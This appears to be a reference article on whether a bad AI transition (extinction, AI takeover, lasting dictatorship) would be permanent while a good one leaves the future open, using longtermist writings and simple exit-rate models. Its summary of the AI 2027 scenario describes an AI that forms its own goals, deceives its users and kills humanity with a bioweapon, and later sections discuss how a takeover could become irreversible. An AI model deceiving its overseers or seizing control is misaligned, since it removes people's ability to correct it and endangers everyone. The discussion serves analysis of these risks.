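# Are bad AI outcomes permanent and good ones not?

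## The argument and the terms it uses

Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-run future matter most, or at least a great deal, in judging what people do now. Many who hold it worry above all about artificial intelligence. They expect an AI transition, a period in which AI systems match and then exceed humans at most tasks while society adjusts. They also expect this transition to pass through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that humans do. Some of them believe that a bad transition would have permanent results, while a good one would leave the future open, with later generations still facing decisive choices.

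Two scenarios from one group of forecasters illustrate the contrast. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over the work of AI research. In one of its two endings, OpenBrain's AI develops its own goals and deceives the people who use it. The US government, racing China, still deploys the AI throughout its military and among its policymakers, and uses it to build robots quickly. Once there are enough robots, the AI releases a bioweapon that kills every human being, leaving nobody to undo what has happened. It then continues industrialising and launches probes to colonise space. This is an AI takeover, in which AI systems with their own goals take lasting control away from humanity. It results from a failure of alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the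 goals its designers or users intend.

The second case comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario the group recommends rather than predicts. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China strike a verified deal, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain) arrives only in 2040. The decade before that is spent solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the whole process reversible. If this works, nobody will have seized the world and the machines will do roughly what people want, but people will still have to settle who governs, what rights digital minds have and who owns the resources of space. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) lists these among the things that could become effectively permanent once AGI exists, so the future in the second case might not stay open for very long.

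### The four steps

Put as an argument, the view runs like this. A "hinge" is a time at which people can influence the long-run future unusually strongly.

1. The bad outcomes of the AI transition are permanent.
2. The good outcomes leave later hinges ahead.
3. So what people decide now is mainly whether humanity loses.
4. This bears on whether longtermists should spend their resources now or save them for later.

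*Charting the precipice*, an essay on how much priority existential risk deserves, gives about the plainest statement of the asymmetry. It argues that humanity will very probably fulfil its potential if it has enough time and that potential stays intact, because setbacks are permanent only if they destroy the ability to recover. If humanity misses a great future, the most likely reason is therefore that its potential was destroyed. This argument depends on a good deal of optimism about what survivors do with their time. Someone without that optimism can accept steps 1 and 2 without accepting the later steps.

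Steps 3 and 4 do not follow from the first two alone. Even if the good outcomes stay open, people today might still have a lasting influence on them by shaping the values, institutions or distribution of power that the survivors start with. Step 3 therefore requires the further premise that such effects are small, fade, or are too unpredictable for anyone to aim at. It also requires that the loss be reasonably likely and that people today be able to do something about it. A permanent catastrophe gives present decisions very little weight if it has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening or if nobody can prevent it.

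Step 4 has a different problem, because steps 1 and 2 support opposite choices. Later hinges are a reason to save, since people will want resources when they arrive, but permanent losses are a reason to spend now, since a fund is useless after an AI takeover. Which reason is stronger depends on the size of the risk, how much spending would reduce it, and whether savings would survive the transition. Some of the missing premises concern physics and engineering, others concern history or economics, and each needs to be tested separately.

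### Parfit's hinge and MacAskill's two worldviews

The phrase "hinge of history" comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he claimed that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote that "We live during the hinge of history". He added that if humanity acts wisely in the next few centuries, it will survive its most dangerous and decisive period, and its descendants could spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, he went further and said that humans might be the only intelligent beings in the observable universe, in which case this might also be the critical part of the universe's history.

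In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) collected these remarks and pointed out that Parfit asserts the claim in his books without arguing for it. The 2015 talk does give one argument, which is that a large asteroid or some other disaster could end human history while everyone lives on a single planet, and settling other planets would guard against quite a lot of those dangers. Parfit's picture already has the asymmetry that steps 1 and 2 describe, since it contrasts an ending with a long survival that he leaves mostly undescribed.

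MacAskill describes two worldviews that might lead someone to agree with Parfit. He calls one of them Time of Perils, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, nuclear weapons gave humanity the power to destroy itself, and synthetic biology may soon produce pathogens able to kill everyone, but within a few centuries the danger passes because people become wise enough to manage their technology or spread out among the planets. More generally, the time of perils is the hypothesis that existential risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives. If the risk instead stayed high indefinitely, humanity could not expect a long future however well it managed this century, and much of the case for placing enormous value on reducing extinction risk would fail.

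In the other worldview, Value Lock-In, humanity is approaching a technology that will let whoever is alive at the time keep their values in force indefinitely and control the broad course of civilisation. MacAskill associates this view most closely with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who identify the technology as AI of greater than human intelligence. In their view, an AI that improves its own ability to improve itself could surpass all of humanity combined, perhaps within days or weeks. Its goals, or people's preferences if they had managed to align it, would then determine what happens to all the accessible resources of the universe.

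In the Time of Perils picture, success means reaching safety, and people then decide what to do with it. Success in the Value Lock-In picture means that good values were in charge when the future became settled. In a preface that MacAskill quotes, Bostrom says superintelligence is probably the last challenge humanity will ever face, "whether we succeed or fail". On that view, step 2 is false, because the good outcome settles the future as permanently as the bad one.

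The Time of Perils view fits step 2 better, though not perfectly. On this view, later generations still have choices but face little risk of ruin, so any hinges in their time concern how good the future is rather than whether there is one. Applying both steps to the AI transition means combining the two worldviews, so that values are locked in if things go badly, but humanity is merely safe if they go well. That combination may be correct, but it needs an explanation of why technology that could lock in bad values would not also lock in good ones.

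One possible explanation is that people would choose to leave the future open. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, MacAskill recommends aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society is well placed to reach something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. He and the philosopher Toby Ord had earlier promoted a related idea, the "long reflection", in which a world safe from calamity takes time to work out what a good future would be. A viatopia would keep a wide variety of futures possible, but MacAskill also wants its structures to be hard to overturn, so even this deliberately open kind of success would be partly fixed.

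### Influentialness, and who should wait

Parfit's claim was too vague to guide spending, and MacAskill replaced it with a measure he calls influentialness, the expected good that one unit of resources does if someone spends it directly at a given time. He took the idea from a model by Philip Trammell, who researches the timing of philanthropy. In the model, influentialness is a scale factor for the opportunities at a given time. The good that a philanthropist does at that time also depends on the amount spent and on how quickly returns diminish as spending grows.

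Influentialness measures what a person could do, whether or not they do it. Somebody in 1910 who knew what Hitler would go on to do, and passed up a chance to steer him away from politics, counts as highly influential. Influentialness also depends on what the person knows. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole future of the species but had no way of knowing it. That person lived at a pivotal time but had hardly any influentialness. Step 2 therefore requires future decisive moments that the people living through them can recognise and act on. Because influentialness covers only direct spending, it leaves out whatever an earlier generation could gain by investing.

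Longtermists disagree over how influential the present is. Urgent longtermism is the view that they should mostly spend their resources now, and patient longtermism is the view that they should mostly save them for later, since invested resources grow. *The emerging school of patient longtermism* (2020), by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes patient longtermists as expecting the crucial moment to come in the future and seeing preparation for it as today's main task. This preparation includes research into priorities and building a lasting movement, as well as investing money. According to 80,000 Hours, most people give some credence to both views, and everyone who takes the patient view seriously would still spend something on present problems.

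### What it means for an outcome to last

"Lock-in" is the usual word for permanence in this debate, and writers use it in stricter and looser senses. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky reserves it for cases in which key facts about society, such as who holds power or which ideologies dominate, stay the same indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines it in terms of predictability. A feature of the world locks in at a certain time if its long-run state is notably uncertain before then and far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability afterwards.

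MacAskill thinks this is the best definition available but still finds the word "lock-in" awkward, for two reasons he gives in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). First, it suggests that nobody can change the situation, whereas in some of the central cases the people in power could change society but never choose to. Second, it suggests that society stops changing. Suppose either the United States or China becomes the world's dominant power after the creation of aligned superintelligence. The winner's system of government might change beyond recognition over the centuries, yet which country won could still affect the value of the whole future. Karnofsky's sense of the word would exclude that case unless something like the ruling power or ideology stayed in place. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition can include it, but only by relying on the words "notable" and "significant",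 which have no sharp boundary.

MacAskill therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An effect is persistently path-dependent if it could easily have gone otherwise, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes the expected value of the future. This definition applies equally to good and bad effects. A constitution that protects liberty would qualify as readily as a tyranny if an AGI could enforce either indefinitely.

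Mathematical models use a cruder measure, the exit rate, which is the chance per century of leaving a given state. The exit rate is *a* for the good state and *b* for the bad one. If *b* is constant, the bad state lasts *n* centuries with probability (1 − *b*)ⁿ. A state with a 1% exit rate has only about a 37% chance of lasting ten thousand years and practically no chance of lasting a million. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the rate has to fall to about 0.007% per century. A state therefore needs a very low exit rate to count as permanent on the timescales that longtermists care about. The lopsided view of the AI transition amounts to the claim that *b* is close to zero and *a* is not.

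### Three bad outcomes and three good ones

An existential catastrophe is extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Because such catastrophes are permanent by definition, step 1 is informative only as a claim about how long the results of particular events would last. Three such events matter here.

**Extinction** is the clearest case of a permanent bad outcome, because an extinct species does not come back. However, if humans died out and most other mammals survived, MacAskill puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation at more than half. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. These are one person's guesses about events hundreds of millions of years away, but they illustrate the difference between permanently losing humanity and permanently losing all civilisation.

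**AI takeover** need not involve extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a misaligned superintelligence that keeps *Homo sapiens* going much as humans conserve giant pandas. The universe would not be left empty either, because the AI systems would probably build a growing civilisation of their own. Calling a takeover bad for the long run therefore means judging that civilisation worse than the human one it replaced. Most people will readily make that judgement about quality, but they can then hardly claim that no one can predict the quality of far-future civilisations.

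**Permanent human dictatorship** is the outcome in which one person, or a small group, rules the world and never loses control. Seizing power does not by itself make it permanent, because a dictator could later cede it. MacAskill allows that a dictator might cede power, or reflect at length and govern well, but he expects neither, because dictators tend to want to entrench themselves and need never listen to an opposing argument.

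Among the good outcomes, **surviving the transition** means only that humanity avoids all three of these disasters during it, which guarantees nothing about the century after. **Existential security** is a state in which existential risk is low and stays low, though people could still live rather badly. A **lasting good order** is a set of good values or institutions that endures, and it is a form of lock-in, just as a lasting dictatorship is.

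The choice of labels can easily make bad outcomes look permanent and good ones not. Comparing permanent dictatorship with mere survival gives a bad outcome that lasts and a good one that leaves the future open, but only because permanence is part of the first description. The difference disappears, again by definition, if the good outcome is a lasting good order. A fair test compares how long the results of similar events would last, such as a dictator taking over the world and the founding of a decent world government.

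Some outcomes may be hard to classify. In the other ending of AI 2027, researchers solve alignment, but the resulting superintelligence answers to a committee of company leaders and government officials. The committee uses its power in a way that is largely good for the world, and rapid growth and prosperity follow. Rodriguez and Cox nonetheless describe the scenario's two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. The second ending could count as surviving the transition or as permanent dictatorship, depending on whether anyone could later remove the committee or its members would ever agree to step down.

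## What simple mathematical models show

We can use the exit rates *a* and *b* to test part of the argument before looking at evidence about AI. Even if a bad outcome would be permanent, the value of avoiding it depends on how long the good outcome would last, and very strongly so in the simplest models.

### Two states and two exit rates

One simple model describes a world that is always in either a good state or a bad state. The good state yields value *v* per century and the bad state yields nothing. The world moves from good to bad at rate *a* and from bad to good at rate *b*. The model and the results drawn from it are this reference's own derivation, although the philosopher Christian Tarsney built a model on much the same idea in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2022).

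Take two copies of this world, one starting in the good state and the other in the bad. If a copy has probability *g* of being in the good state this century, its probability for the next century is

*g*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *g*)*b* = *b* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*g*,

because it can either stay good or recover. Both copies follow the same rule. Subtracting one from the other therefore removes the *b* that stands alone, and the gap between the two probabilities shrinks by the factor (1 − *a* − *b*) every century. The gap starts at 1, so after *t* centuries it is (1 − *a* − *b*)ᵗ. Multiplying each century's gap by *v* and adding up all the centuries gives the total value of starting in the good state:

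*v*/(*a* + *b*).

| Chance per century of leaving the good state (*a*) | Chance per century of leaving the bad state (*b*) | Value of starting in the good state |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 5*v* |
| 0.1% | 0 | 1,000*v* |
| 0.1% | 1% | about 91*v* |
| 1% | 0.1% | about 91*v* |

Avoiding a permanent bad state has lasting value only if the good state also lasts. In the first row, the bad state is permanent, but avoiding it is worth only five centuries of good life, because a world that escapes it has a one-in-five chance of falling into it each century afterward.

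The last two rows agree because the formula contains only the sum of the two rates, and the larger rate dominates the sum. If *a* is 0.1%, learning that a bad outcome is permanent, so that *b* is zero rather than 1%, multiplies the value of avoiding it by eleven. If *a* is 20%, learning this raises the value by only 5%. Whether bad outcomes are permanent should therefore matter rather little to someone who expects good ones to be fragile.

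This makes steps 1 and 2 harder to accept together. If the later hinges in step 2 are further chances for humanity to lose everything, they raise *a* and make getting past the present one less valuable. If they are choices about how to use a future that is already secure, *a* can stay tiny and getting past the present danger remains just as important. "The future stays open" can describe either case, but only the second supports the claim that avoiding loss now is enormously valuable.

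If the bad state yields *w* per century instead of nothing, *v* − *w* replaces *v*. The stakes would be smaller if machines took over and built a fairly good civilisation, and larger if a dictatorship full of suffering made *w* negative. The difference fades at the same rate whatever the value of *w*.

### Constant risk

In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad applies similar reasoning to the beliefs that existential risk this century is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. People often hold both beliefs, but he argues that the first usually undermines the second, although most people would expect it to provide support. He uses 20% as his working figure for the risk. To keep the dispute away from ethics, he accepts standard expected-value reasoning and allows that extra future lives may add value.

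He starts from what he calls the Simple Model, which Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credits to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century of human existence has the same value *v*, each carries the same risk *r*, and every existential catastrophe is an extinction after which nothing of value happens. This is the two-state model with *a* equal to *r* and *b* equal to zero, so Thorstad grants step 1 in full. The expected value of the future is

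*V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% the whole future is worth 4*v*, and at 0.1% it is worth 999*v*. (The two-state model gives 5*v* and 1,000*v* because it counts the starting century in full, whereas the Simple Model counts a century only if humanity survives it.)

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival brings the value of this century and of everything expected to follow, which together come to *v*/*r*. Multiplying the two gives

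*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The level of risk cancels out. When risk is high, a given fractional cut saves the future more often, but the future it saves is shorter in the same proportion. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even removing it altogether is worth only *v*.

Comparing equal fractional cuts in risk may be misleading, since going from 20% to 10% is probably harder than going from 2% to 1%. If people instead cut the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, pessimism about the risk lowers the value of the cut more. That value is the size of the cut times *v*/*r*, so a cut of a tenth of a percentage point is worth a hundred times more when the risk is 0.2% than when it is 20%.

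Later centuries may be better or more populous than this one. Thorstad considers one version in which a century's value grows in proportion to its distance from the present, and another in which it grows with the square of that distance. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth *fv*/*r* in the first version and *fv*(2 − *r*)/*r*² in the second. His results for a 10% cut follow, with the constant case added from the formula above.

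| Growth in the value of a century | *r* = 20% | *r* = 2% | *r* = 0.2% | *r* = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Linear | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* | 500*v* |
| Quadratic | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* | about 5 million *v* |

Astronomical values appear in the bottom row only where risk is already low. Growth makes the distant future matter more, but high risk keeps people from reaching it. Faster growth therefore widens the gap between optimists' and pessimists' estimates.

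Lasting institutions might lower the risk in many centuries at once. On the Simple Model, removing all risk for the next *N* centuries is worth only *N* times *v*, because the risk then returns to its old level. Permanently cutting the risk in each century by a fraction *f* is worth [*f*/(1 − *f*)] × *v*/*r*. At 20% risk, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of *v*. A permanent 90% cut would be an extraordinary achievement, but it is worth only 45*v* because it still leaves a 2% chance of extinction in every century. Only ending the risk completely and permanently would have unlimited value, and Thorstad knows of no proposal that could do so.

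### A short time of perils

The assumption that changes these results most is that the danger soon passes. Thorstad models the time of perils as *N* centuries at a high risk *r*, followed by an endless period at a much lower risk, here called *s*. Once humanity reaches safety, its future is worth *W* = *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹*W*.

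The first term covers the perilous period and can never exceed *v*. The rest comes from the second term, which is the increase in the chance of surviving all the perilous centuries, multiplied by the value of the safe future.

This example applies his formula to the simplest case. If this century carries a 20% risk and every later century carries 0.1%, completely removing this century's risk is worth 0.2*v* + 0.2 × 999*v* = 200*v*. If the risk stays at 20% for ever, removing it this century is worth only *v*. The danger to people alive today and the permanence of a bad outcome are the same in both cases, so the 200-fold difference in value comes from the 200-fold difference in later risk.

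Thorstad concludes that the time of perils supports astronomical value only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is very low. His figures for a 10% cut, with risk at 20% throughout the perilous period, illustrate how hard these conditions are to meet.

| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
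| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

(His running text gives 160 centuries for two perilous centuries followed by a 0.1% risk, but his formula and table both give 16.)

He illustrates the first condition with an analogy. If a person faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend, but will likely have a long and happy life afterwards, they should spend heavily on surviving the weekend. If the same daily risk lasted a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and would do better to spend the money on enjoying the time left.

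### Reasons to expect the danger to pass

Thorstad doubts that both conditions hold. Pessimists think risk is high because people have invented technologies of unprecedented destructive power. Future technologies will probably be even more powerful, so by the same reasoning risk should rise. Anyone who expects a steep fall in risk needs to explain what would cause it.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, and Ord lists virtues such as patience and unity that a whole civilisation might acquire. Thorstad thinks the proposal lacks detail and examines unity as an example. Several countries already have at least 5% of the world's population, so merging all countries into one actor would multiply the number of people whose safety such a country cares about by at most twenty. He thinks pessimists need an effect several orders of magnitude larger.

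Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In Aschenbrenner's growth model, risk rises as people consume more and falls as they produce more safety. As a society grows richer, extra consumption adds less to people's wellbeing and they have more to lose, so an optimally run society moves workers and researchers into safety. Risk climbs for a while and then falls towards zero, under some conditions quickly enough to leave a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Thorstad replies that the risks pessimists fear most, rogue AI and engineered pathogens, come from technology rather than consumption. Safety research can also create dangers, since a technique for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could be used to steer them towards it. Real societies also don't allocate resources optimally. Safety benefits every country, and each would like the others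 to pay for it.

The remaining hope he examines is settling other planets. This would protect people well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at about one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. A few colonists on Mars would hardly stop a superintelligent machine that had conquered the Earth. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but we are many millennia from building them, far too long for the time of perils to be short.

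In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the reason that matters most here, which is that AI might itself end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks, as Bostrom has suggested. Thorstad says only that an answer would depend on conceptual and empirical questions too difficult for a single paper. His conclusions about wisdom, wealth and space therefore leave open whether an AI transition that went well could bring *a* close to zero. But if it did so by placing one system permanently in charge, step 2 would be true only of the choices that system left to people.

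### Replies to the low values

The most direct objection is to the assumption that a constant risk remains after the danger has passed. Even at the lowest level in Thorstad's table, one in ten thousand per century, the chance of surviving ten billion years is about 1 in 10⁴³⁴³. A model with such a floor assumes away a very long-lived civilisation, so it cannot provide evidence against one. Humanity has some chance of lasting indefinitely if risk keeps falling fast enough for the total across all future centuries to be finite. For example, if risk starts at 20% and halves every century, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is about 65% (own calculation). Without a catastrophe, the physical limits of the universe would determine how long the future lasts.

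This objection refutes any claim that the future must be short. But it gives no reason to expect risk to keep falling, and an endless decline is harder to explain than a single drop to a low level. Risk could conceivably keep falling if a civilisation kept adding settlements that fail independently, because the chance that all of them fail in the same century shrinks exponentially with their number. For ten settlements that each have an even chance of failing in a given century, that chance is about one in a thousand. This reasoning fits misaligned AI poorly, because one system could attack every settlement.

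Human history may give another reason to expect a return to safety, though a weaker one than it first appears. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 3,000 centuries, and a species facing a 0.1% risk of extinction in each would have had only about a 5% chance of surviving this long. Low risk has therefore been normal, so the surprising part of the time-of-perils hypothesis may be that risk is high now, which pessimists already believe. But if risk rose because of technologies that nobody can uninvent, the level before their invention is a poor guide to the level afterwards, and a lasting increase seems about as natural as a temporary spike.

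People who are unsure which of these pictures is right can weight each by its probability. Suppose someone gives a 10% probability to the favourable case worked out above, in which risk falls to 0.1% after this century, and 90% to a constant risk of 20%. Removing this century's risk is then worth 0.1 × 200*v* + 0.9 × *v*, or about 21*v* (own calculation). Nearly all of that value comes from the favourable case, even though it is much less likely. Thorstad doubts the favourable case, but it would contribute more than the constant-risk case unless its probability were below about half a per cent.

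His growth variants also leave out a sudden jump in value. If risk stayed at 20% but every century after this one were worth a thousand times as much as the present one, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth about 80*v* (own calculation). Such a jump is plausible, since present-day civilisation uses a tiny share of the sun's energy. Reducing risk could then be enormously valuable even if the good state lasted only a few centuries, because its value would come more from scale than from permanence.

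"Low reward" here means low compared with claims of astronomical value. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may be very worthwhile, and that benefits to people alive today might justify some efforts.

### Events that end either state

Tarsney gives the permanence of bad states as much attention as the permanence of good ones. He considers attempts to make a persistent difference by putting the world in a better state than it would otherwise have been in. Such an attempt succeeds only if the better state lasts (persistence) and the worse state would also have lasted without the intervention (complement persistence).

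"Exogenous nullifying events" can end either state. These are later events, independent of the original effort, that leave the world in the same state whether or not the effort succeeded. In the main example, the better state is the existence of an intelligent civilisation somewhere in the part of the universe that people could reach. A negative nullifying event, such as a war or a pathogen, destroys the civilisation that the effort saved from the original catastrophe. A positive one brings about an intelligent civilisation even if humanity has died out, as when another intelligent species evolves on Earth or aliens arrive.

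This explains why *a* and *b* add up in the two-state model. The first fall or recovery puts the two copies of the world in the same state, and from then on they share the same future. In Tarsney's version, the chance that no nullifying event has happened after *t* years is e⁻ᵏᵗ, where *k* (*r* in his notation) is the combined yearly rate of both kinds of event. In an earlier version of *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2019) notes that for small rates this is practically the same as compounding a fixed chance in each period, as the century-by-century models do.

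The idea also applies to dictatorship. Preventing a world dictatorship this century would make little difference to the far future if another was likely to arise in the next century, or if the first was likely to collapse soon anyway.

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Research on pandemics would slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now. He deliberately makes assumptions unfavourable to the research. He supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise that chance by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys two trillionths of that labour. The $1 million would therefore raise the chance by 2 in 10¹⁴.

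In his cubic growth model, people start settling other stars in the year 3022 and spread in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, so the resources they can reach grow with the cube of time. The pandemic research is worth more than the public health programmes if nullifying events happen at a rate below about 0.000135 per year, or roughly 1.3% per century. Near that threshold, the result is very sensitive to the rate. The research is worth about three times as much as the health programmes at one event per 10,000 years, and about 33,000 times as much at one per 100,000 years. Even at the lower rate, almost all of its value arrives within about the first million years.

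If humanity stays in the solar system and stops growing, the rate of nullifying events has to be below about 0.000000012 per year, or a little over one in a million per century. Tarsney considers this extremely demanding, since the rate at which another intelligent species evolves might alone be higher. But the threshold depends heavily on his other assumptions. If $1 million could buy a one-in-ten-billion reduction in risk and the later civilisation supported a hundred times today's value, the rate could be as high as 0.006 per year, or about a 45% chance of a nullifying event in each century.

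Nobody knows the true rate. Tarsney thinks it is probably below one in a hundred per year and sees no clear reason to exclude one in 10²⁰. Averaging over such a range favours the long-term option, because very low rates, though unlikely, would make that option vastly more valuable. In an example from Thornley's *Summary* of the paper, the cubic growth model has a one in a thousand chance of being correct. If it is correct, there is a one in a thousand chance that the rate is no more than a millionth per year, and a one in a million chance that each star supports 10²⁵ lives. Those probabilities are enough to make the expected value of the research over a hundred billion times that of public health. Many people distrust expected-value reasoning when the answer depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, so Tarsney calls his conclusions mixed.

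Tarsney's model starts a thousand years from now, so it is compatible with a time of perils in the coming centuries. It also covers a problem that has little to do with catastrophes. Some institutions or values may well be able to last for a very long time once established, but people today may be unable to tell which ones, or what would make them last. Tarsney treats this as a failure of persistence too, because the effects of an effort aimed at the wrong target fade.

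### Comparing the present with a later hinge

All of these models concern the value of avoiding a loss now. Step 3 is the stronger claim that avoiding loss is what sets the present apart. Testing it requires comparing the present with later hinges. The comparison below is original to this reference.

Suppose that humanity faces two hinges. At the present one it has a probability *p* of permanent loss, and at the later one, if it gets that far, a probability *q*. Surviving both is worth *V*, any loss is worth nothing, and the value produced between the two is small enough to ignore. The expected value of the future is then (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*V*. Removing the first risk raises it by *p*(1 − *q*)*V*, and removing the second raises it by *q*(1 − *p*)*V*. Dividing one gain by the other gives

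[*p*/(1 − *p*)] ÷ [*q*/(1 − *q*)],

which is the ratio of the odds of loss at the two hinges.

If the risk is 20% now and 5% later, the odds are 0.25 and about 0.053, so removing the present risk is worth 4.75 times as much as removing the later one. If both risks are 20%, or both are 1%, removing either is worth the same. The loss is permanent in all of these cases. Permanence makes both risks important, but the present one matters more only if something else differs, which here is the size of the risk.

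Making both losses less permanent barely changes the comparison. If each loss has an even chance of being reversed in time to leave the rest of the future unharmed, the effective risks halve to 10% and 2.5%, but the ratio only falls from 4.75 to about 4.3. If only the earlier loss is reversible in this way, the ratio falls to about 2.1. So permanence can favour the present when losses now would be harder to undo than losses later. Describing how final an AI takeover would be doesn't show this, because the argument depends on how reversible losses are in one period compared with the other.

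The ratio compares removing each risk entirely, which may be far easier at one hinge than at the other. For equal cuts of one percentage point, the ratio is (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), or about 1.2 in the 20% and 5% example. Most of the present's advantage in that example therefore comes from having more risk to remove. The decision about when to spend also depends heavily on how well people can remove that risk and whether resources saved today would still exist at the later hinge.

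Several later critical moments can together carry more risk than the present, even if each is less dangerous. Suppose that today's risk is 20% and that twenty later moments each carry a 5% risk. Humanity would have only about a 36% chance of getting through all twenty. Removing today's risk would therefore raise its chance of reaching the end safely by about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 if there were no later risks. Removing all twenty later risks would raise it by about 51 points.

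## Engineering and physical arguments that bad outcomes would last

In the models, *b*, the chance of leaving a bad state, is an assumed value. The actual chance depends on what could end that state, and the ways extinction might be remedied have little in common with the ways a dictatorship might fall.

### Extinction and whoever comes next

Humans would not return from extinction, so for humanity *b* is zero. For civilisation it is higher, because a successor species or alien settlers might replace humans. If MacAskill's odds for each are taken as 50%, the region has a one-in-four chance of staying empty. If the replacements would on average do as well as humans, preventing human extinction is worth a quarter of what it would be worth if humans could not be replaced. That fits MacAskill's example of a 75% cut.

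The size of the cut depends on how good the replacements would be. If they were half as good as humans, the cut would be 37.5%. If they were more than a third better than humans, preventing human extinction would make the future worse in expectation (own calculations). So anyone who thinks that preventing extinction is good for the long run needs some view about how humans compare with species that don't exist yet, not just the belief that civilisation is better than nothing.

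Little evidence supports these figures. For the first guess, the notes in Forethought's *Better Futures*, the collection that includes MacAskill's essay, cite only his earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*. They add that the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end would also seriously threaten the planet's long-term habitability. For the second guess, the notes cite one paper by S. Jay Olson and another by the economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues. Nobody has observed an alien civilisation, so such estimates have to rely heavily on the fact that humans exist and on how early in the universe's history they appeared.

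*Children of time*, a paper on the evolution of intelligence, offers some separate support for the first guess. It argues that life has diversified exponentially, producing an ever wider range of minds and behaviour, so the odds of a technological species have been rising for hundreds of millions of years. It concludes that humans are probably the first such species on Earth but are unlikely to be the last. The same evidence can be read more pessimistically, because open-ended cumulative culture, in which each generation keeps and improves the inventions of the one before, has appeared only once. Its late appearance is also what we would expect if it needed a long run of lucky accidents.

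How far human extinction would set evolution back also depends on its cause. An engineered pathogen that infected only humans would leave apes and other clever animals alive. An asteroid large enough to kill every land vertebrate heavier than 25 kilograms would set evolution back much further.

On MacAskill's guesses, a successor species has an even chance of appearing over 500 million years, which makes *b* about 1.4 in ten million per century (own calculation). The value of avoiding a bad state depends on the sum of *a* and *b*, so such a small *b* makes no practical difference unless *a* is about as small. If *a* is 0.1% per century, a surviving humanity would last about 100,000 years on average, and a new species appearing hundreds of millions of years later would hardly change the value of having saved humanity. The 75% cut therefore applies in full only if a surviving civilisation would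 last far longer than its replacement would take to appear.

### Whether an AI civilisation would stay worse

An AI takeover would probably leave behind a growing AI civilisation, and MacAskill thinks that civilisation would plausibly keep aliens from settling here. The loss would therefore be permanent only if humans could never regain control and the AI civilisation was and remained worse than a human one.

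In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that a loss of influence is permanent only once people have no realistic means of restoring it, and that each step towards that point needs its own evidence. People who delegate a great deal to AI might keep the right to overrule it or the ability to replace it. If humans survived a takeover, their prospects would depend partly on whether the AI systems still needed them, for instance to run power stations and chip factories. Once robots did that work, humans would face an opponent that controlled nearly all the world's weapons and industry, and recovery would be very unlikely.

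People who expect the AI civilisation to be worse usually argue that its goals would be whatever its training happened to produce, so it could fill the galaxy with activity that benefits nobody, including the AI systems themselves. But the welfare of AI systems may matter, in which case their civilisation could contain a great deal of good. MacAskill sees no strong reason to trust the judgement that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one while declining to judge whether the long-run future would go better under American or Chinese hegemony. One objection is that human futures resemble one another far more than any of them resembles an AI future. MacAskill replies that human futures that are equally easy to imagine today probably differ enormously in value.

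Several facts about software suggest that a bad AI civilisation would stay bad. AI systems don't age, they can copy themselves exactly, and they can restore an earlier version after a mistake. However, Forethought's *AGI and Lock-In*, which examines such methods in detail, assumes that people have solved alignment and explicitly leaves aside whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover. Whenever a misaligned AI built a more capable successor, it would have to align that successor with its own goals, and it might fail. Many AI systems with different goals might also compete for control.

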